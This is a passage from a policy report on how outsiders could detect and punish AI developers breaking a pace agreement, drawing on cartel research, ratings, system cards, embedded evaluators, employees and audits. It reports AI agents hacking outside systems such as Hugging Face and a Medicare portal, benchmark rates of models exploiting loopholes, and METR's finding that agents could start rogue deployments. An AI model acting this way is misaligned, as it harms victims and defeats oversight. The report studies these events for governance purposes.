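Rivals know the most about a developer's conduct, and in most of the models they are the ones who punish it. The evidence from cartels suggests they would do so reluctantly, because retaliation is expensive and companies that need each other's cooperation have reason to overlook small breaches. Compensation worked better than retaliation for cartels, but competing AI developers would risk antitrust trouble if they copied it. Rivals may be more useful as sources of information than as punishers, provided someone else checks their accusations.

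Customers punished dirty restaurants when they had a simple grade to read when choosing, a personal interest in avoiding illness and somewhere else to eat. The first two conditions would not hold for many breaches of an AI agreement. The buyer of a coding assistant gains nothing directly if its developer keeps to an agreed pace of research. Levenstein and Suslow found that even large customers seldom acted against cartels that were overcharging them. Some bargained for a discount instead. In the Dutch market for bitumen, used in paving roads, a group of large builders joined the suppliers in fixing prices, which got them a bigger rebate than their smaller competitors received. A big corporate customer that disliked an AI developer's conduct could similarly ask for better terms or extra safeguards for itself, which would leave the public no safer.

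Governments imposed the heaviest penalties in these examples. A regulator shut a nuclear plant, and antitrust authorities ended almost 80 percent of the cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's sample. That share is inflated because the sample contains only cartels that the authorities caught. However, *Cartels and Collusion*, a chapter reviewing the wider evidence, also names effective antitrust policy as the most important determinant of breakup. INPO's two referrals suggest that the threat of government action can matter even when it is rarely used.

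A government can also punish breaches poorly. It may respond to one developer's breach with stricter rules for all, which is another form of joint punishment, or hesitate to act against a company it regards as a national asset in a race with another country.

Lost time may be the most effective penalty for AI developers. Suppose a developer's revenue doubles every year and skipping a test saves it a month. If the regulator has a 50 percent chance of catching each skipped test, it could remove the incentive to skip by delaying the release by a little over two months each time it catches one (own calculation). If the only penalty were a loss of customers, the developer would have to lose about 11 percent of its revenue permanently for the same effect. A delay also gives the regulator time to require the missing test.

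## What outsiders can see of AI developers

A regulator can delay a release over a skipped test only if it learns that the developer skipped the test. Evidence about AI developers now comes from ratings, the companies' own documents, accidents, employees and a few outside evaluators. The usefulness of this evidence depends on whether it identifies the developer responsible, whether it shows what the developer did or only the harm that followed, how often it is wrong, and how late it arrives.

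### Ratings and system cards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade each company's safety practices, is the closest thing AI developers have to the hygiene grades posted in restaurant windows. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the highest grade among the nine companies in the summer 2026 edition was Anthropic's C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

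Unlike restaurant inspectors, who go into the kitchen, the reviewers of AI companies rely on public material and what the companies choose to tell them. Fortune (2025) reported that only five of eight companies had answered the survey for an earlier edition of their review.

The reviewers can therefore judge written policies far better than conduct. This is still useful, because some breaches happen in writing. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. Such changes, like Anthropic's in February, are easy to detect with hardly any risk of a false alarm. A company that ignored its policy without changing it would be much harder to catch.

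The index is also slow, with a new edition only about twice a year. An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian Medicare portal before the summer grades came out in early July, but the Australian government didn't hear of this until September. A few days after the grades came out, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's C grade could hardly have reflected either event, and the Future of Life Institute still listed the summer edition in early December.

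Outsiders can also test the models themselves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker, launched in December by the start-up Gray Swan, that covers 17 benchmarks. One of them measures how often a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task. The rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Other researchers can repeat tests like these, which should expose mistakes. But outsiders can't tell from a bad score whether the developer skipped safety work or tried hard and failed, and they can't test a model that the developer keeps to itself.

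Most public data on model safety still comes from the developers. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. In an August update to its GPT-5.6 models, for example, OpenAI reported that neither of two models had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI, which chose the tests and set the threshold, kept the same safeguards as before.

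METR, the evaluator that Fudenberg and Koh suggested for monitoring an agreement, has been able to compare some of Anthropic's publications with internal evidence. Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models in risk reports. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey.

Anthropic's August report came in a public and a private version, whose wording Brinsa compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but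 found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic reported in its system card for Haiku 5.5 that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before, while METR put the figure at 1.9. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

These gaps are small. METR's estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes 1.7. But each time, Anthropic's published account was more reassuring than METR thought the evidence justified, and readers without METR's access could not have known this.

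### How long incidents stayed hidden

Several AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026, and the dates give a rough idea of how late outsiders learn of such incidents. The dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The delays are this report's own calculations.

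| Developer and target | When it happened | When others learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 5 days to disclosure, at least 9 to the name of the developer |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | The Australian government learned of it on 10 September | 84 days |
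| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Google, three companies | May | Google confirmed the case in September | 3 to 5 months |

Attacks became public fastest when the victim noticed and announced them. A secret training run has no victim to do this, so the slower cases are probably a better guide to how long it would stay hidden. Even the longest delay in the table is shorter than the seven months that Fudenberg and Koh's model allowed in the earlier example with a hazard of 0.25, though that example was only an illustration.

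All four cases were accidents, not breaches of an agreement. A developer that broke its word on purpose would try harder to hide it. But some of these delays may have been innocent, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, and the dates alone don't show how long each company knew before it spoke.

The table omits undisclosed cases, which makes the delays look shorter than they are. Suppose half of all incidents become public after one month and half after a year. Someone who studied only incidents from the past six months would miss the slower half and calculate an average delay of one month, when the true average is six and a half months.

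The number of cases missing from the public record is a matter for the courts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general called the attack on Hugging Face just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation, and the count depends on what qualifies as an incident. If it is even roughly right, the public record missed much of what happened inside one of the world's most closely watched companies.

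### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is itself an evaluator that wants access inside AI developers, but its point holds for any breach during training or internal use.

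METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was an early attempt to look further inside AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR studied their most capable internal models and non-public information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion was that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge.

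METR's report was much better evidence of conduct than a rating. But its main conclusion was about AI companies in general, so it is closer to an aggregate signal than an individual one as a basis for punishment. It also covered only companies that had agreed to take part. METR published it on 19 May, nine weeks after the end of the period it covered.

In September, Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that independent evaluators should work inside the companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company too. The two companies have since acted quite differently.

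A METR team began receiving employee-like access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less generous terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological part of a risk report, needs approval to publish.

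In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four partners: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees about the terms, describing its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* as "not comparable" to that of an employee.

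| Evaluator and host | Access | Duration | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of internal risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | From October 2026 | Narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed questions, models and periods; approved employees only | Four months | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
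| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Redactions, and nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

The ban on publishing results about internal models matters most for an agreement on pace, because a company that secretly raced ahead would do so with these models. The OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will receive Transluce's full findings, but rivals won't.

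The length of a pilot also matters, because OpenAI knows in advance when each one begins and ends. A six-week pilot covers 12 percent of a year and a four-month pilot covers 33 percent. If evaluators could see only current work, the company could wait for them to leave, as the operator in von Stengel's game can wait until the inspector has used up the last visit. Training logs and old transcripts reduce this problem if they are complete, because they let evaluators check past work.

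### Conclusions without the evidence

From 12 August to 29 October, METR used internal data and staff interviews to investigate how quickly Anthropic's research was speeding up. It published its findings a week later, which is fast for this field. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the top-level conclusions in full, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

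Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that a full account of what caused the speed-up would show others how to go faster.

This is a reasonable defence, and it fits the earlier idea of an evaluator who reports only whether a developer has kept to an agreed pace. But there was no agreed pace, so METR published Anthropic's actual pace. Rivals learned from the report that Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they also learned that it had trained at least three unreleased models since the summer, the first finished in July. In Armstrong and colleagues'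 model, this kind of knowledge about a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous.

Evaluators with deep access also become targets for thieves. METR disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models from it in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes no sensitive information got out. A developer worried about its secrets could cite such incidents as a reason to refuse access, much as Coe and Vaynman would predict.

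Evaluators also vary in how independent they are of developers. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer with which they have other significant business. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to technical help than to monitoring.

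Even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's permission to do another evaluation. Since Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, a group that published a damaging finding might not be invited back. A regulator could weaken the incentive to withhold such findings by assigning evaluators itself.

### Employees as sources

Employees can often answer questions that an accident leaves open, such as whether the company skipped a test on purpose. They know which developer is responsible because they work there, and they may know about a breach on the day it happens. But their accounts can be wrong or one-sided, and they come at unpredictable times, often after the employee has left the company.

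Some of what insiders disclose is opinion. *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned in September with a public call for a pause. He was warning about where the technology was heading, which is different from giving evidence that a company broke a particular promise.

OpenAI's pilots show how hard it is to give employees a safe way to speak to outside evaluators. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replies that evaluators may ask to speak to more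 people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

The rule about confirmation is sensible because it keeps rumours out of a public report and so lowers the false alarm rate. The rule about unapproved employees lowers the detection probability, because the employees with the most to say about a breach may be the least willing to let their employer know they are talking. In Kamei and Nesterov's experiment, a fee of less than a penny stopped most reports.

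Three employees who worked on safety at OpenAI lost their jobs before the pilots began, and later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, colleagues may now hesitate to help an evaluator. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would let employees speak at less risk and without going public.

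### Auditors and the law

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists the accord's commitments. Each company should monitor its models with internal controls, set up a team to oversee those controls, have an outside party assess them, and give the results to an independent committee of its board.

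The accord is voluntary, and its auditors report to the board, not to rivals or the public. The auditors would check for the controls that signatories promised to put on their own systems. The signatories made no promise about their pace of development, so a company could race at full speed and still pass. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI were both describing their evaluators partly as a way to comply with the accord, which asks for less than their chief executives had promised on 12 September.

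The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and these meetings may matter more than the audits. A lawsuit already accuses four developers of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. If the meetings gave developers legal protection to discuss the pace of improvement, developers could at least define what counts as a breach.

Laws can set some of the terms that companies now set for themselves. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, so a developer there won't be able to postpone one when the results might be awkward. But annual audits are slow. If a breach is equally likely at any time of year and the auditor needs two months to report, the breach will be reported after eight months on average and 14 at most (own calculation). California's registry of auditors concerns a different weakness, which is that developers can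 choose any auditor they like.

The European Union's AI Act grants stronger formal powers. The European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine a company that refuses access. These checks follow no fixed schedule that companies could plan around, but the powers deter only if developers believe the Commission has the staff and the will to use them.

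### Which numbers anyone could estimate

The models in the earlier sections depend on the detection probability q, the false alarm rate f and the detection lag L. AI developers have not announced an agreed pace, so there are no breaches to count, and estimates of q, f and L have to come from comparable cases.

The delay before outsiders learn of a breach is the easiest thing to estimate. Known accidents took between nine days and about five months to become public with the developer named. METR published its two rounds of assessment in 2026 one week and nine weeks after they ended, and the publications were about six months apart. But when research speeds up, a developer makes more progress during the same delay. At the pace METR found at Anthropic, a breach hidden for four months brings as much progress as one hidden for nearly eight months would have brought before the speedup.

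To estimate q, outsiders would need to know how many incidents there were, but they know only of some that came to light. Evaluators could fill in part of the gap by going through a company's records. If they found 40 incidents, of which the public already knew 10, they would estimate that about a quarter become public. That estimate would probably be too high, because the incidents that are easiest to find in the records are also likely to be the ones that became public.

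A more direct method would be to stage violations and count how many the evaluators find. OpenAI and METR have tested OpenAI's monitoring systems in a similar way, but to see whether the company could catch its AI agents. Precise results would take time. If evaluators found 8 of 20 staged violations, the detection probability could still be anywhere from about 19 to 64 percent (own calculation), a range that includes the 32 percent Gan's model requires.

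The false alarm rate is harder to estimate, since that requires developers known to have complied. For the pace of capability growth, however, METR's confidence interval gives some indication. Suppose an agreement lets capabilities grow at up to 1.5 times their earlier rate, and evaluators can measure growth about as precisely as METR did. To keep false alarms at 5 percent for a developer growing at exactly the permitted rate, evaluators would have to ignore any measurement below about 1.95 times the earlier rate. They would then catch 56 percent of developers growing at twice the earlier rate, and only 15 percent of those growing at 1.65 times that rate (own calculation, assuming normally distributed errors in the logarithm of the rate).

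With the payoffs used throughout and δ = 0.9, a 5 percent false alarm rate requires a q of 21 percent. Evaluators could therefore deter a flagrant breach but perhaps not a modest one, though a modest breach also gains the developer less. The calculation leaves out errors that affect every measurement alike. For example, METR warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress.

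An agreement could avoid much of this noise by limiting something easier to count, such as training compute. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with considerable uncertainty. Inspectors who counted only chips would have raised very few false alarms at Anthropic in 2026, but they would have missed the doubling.
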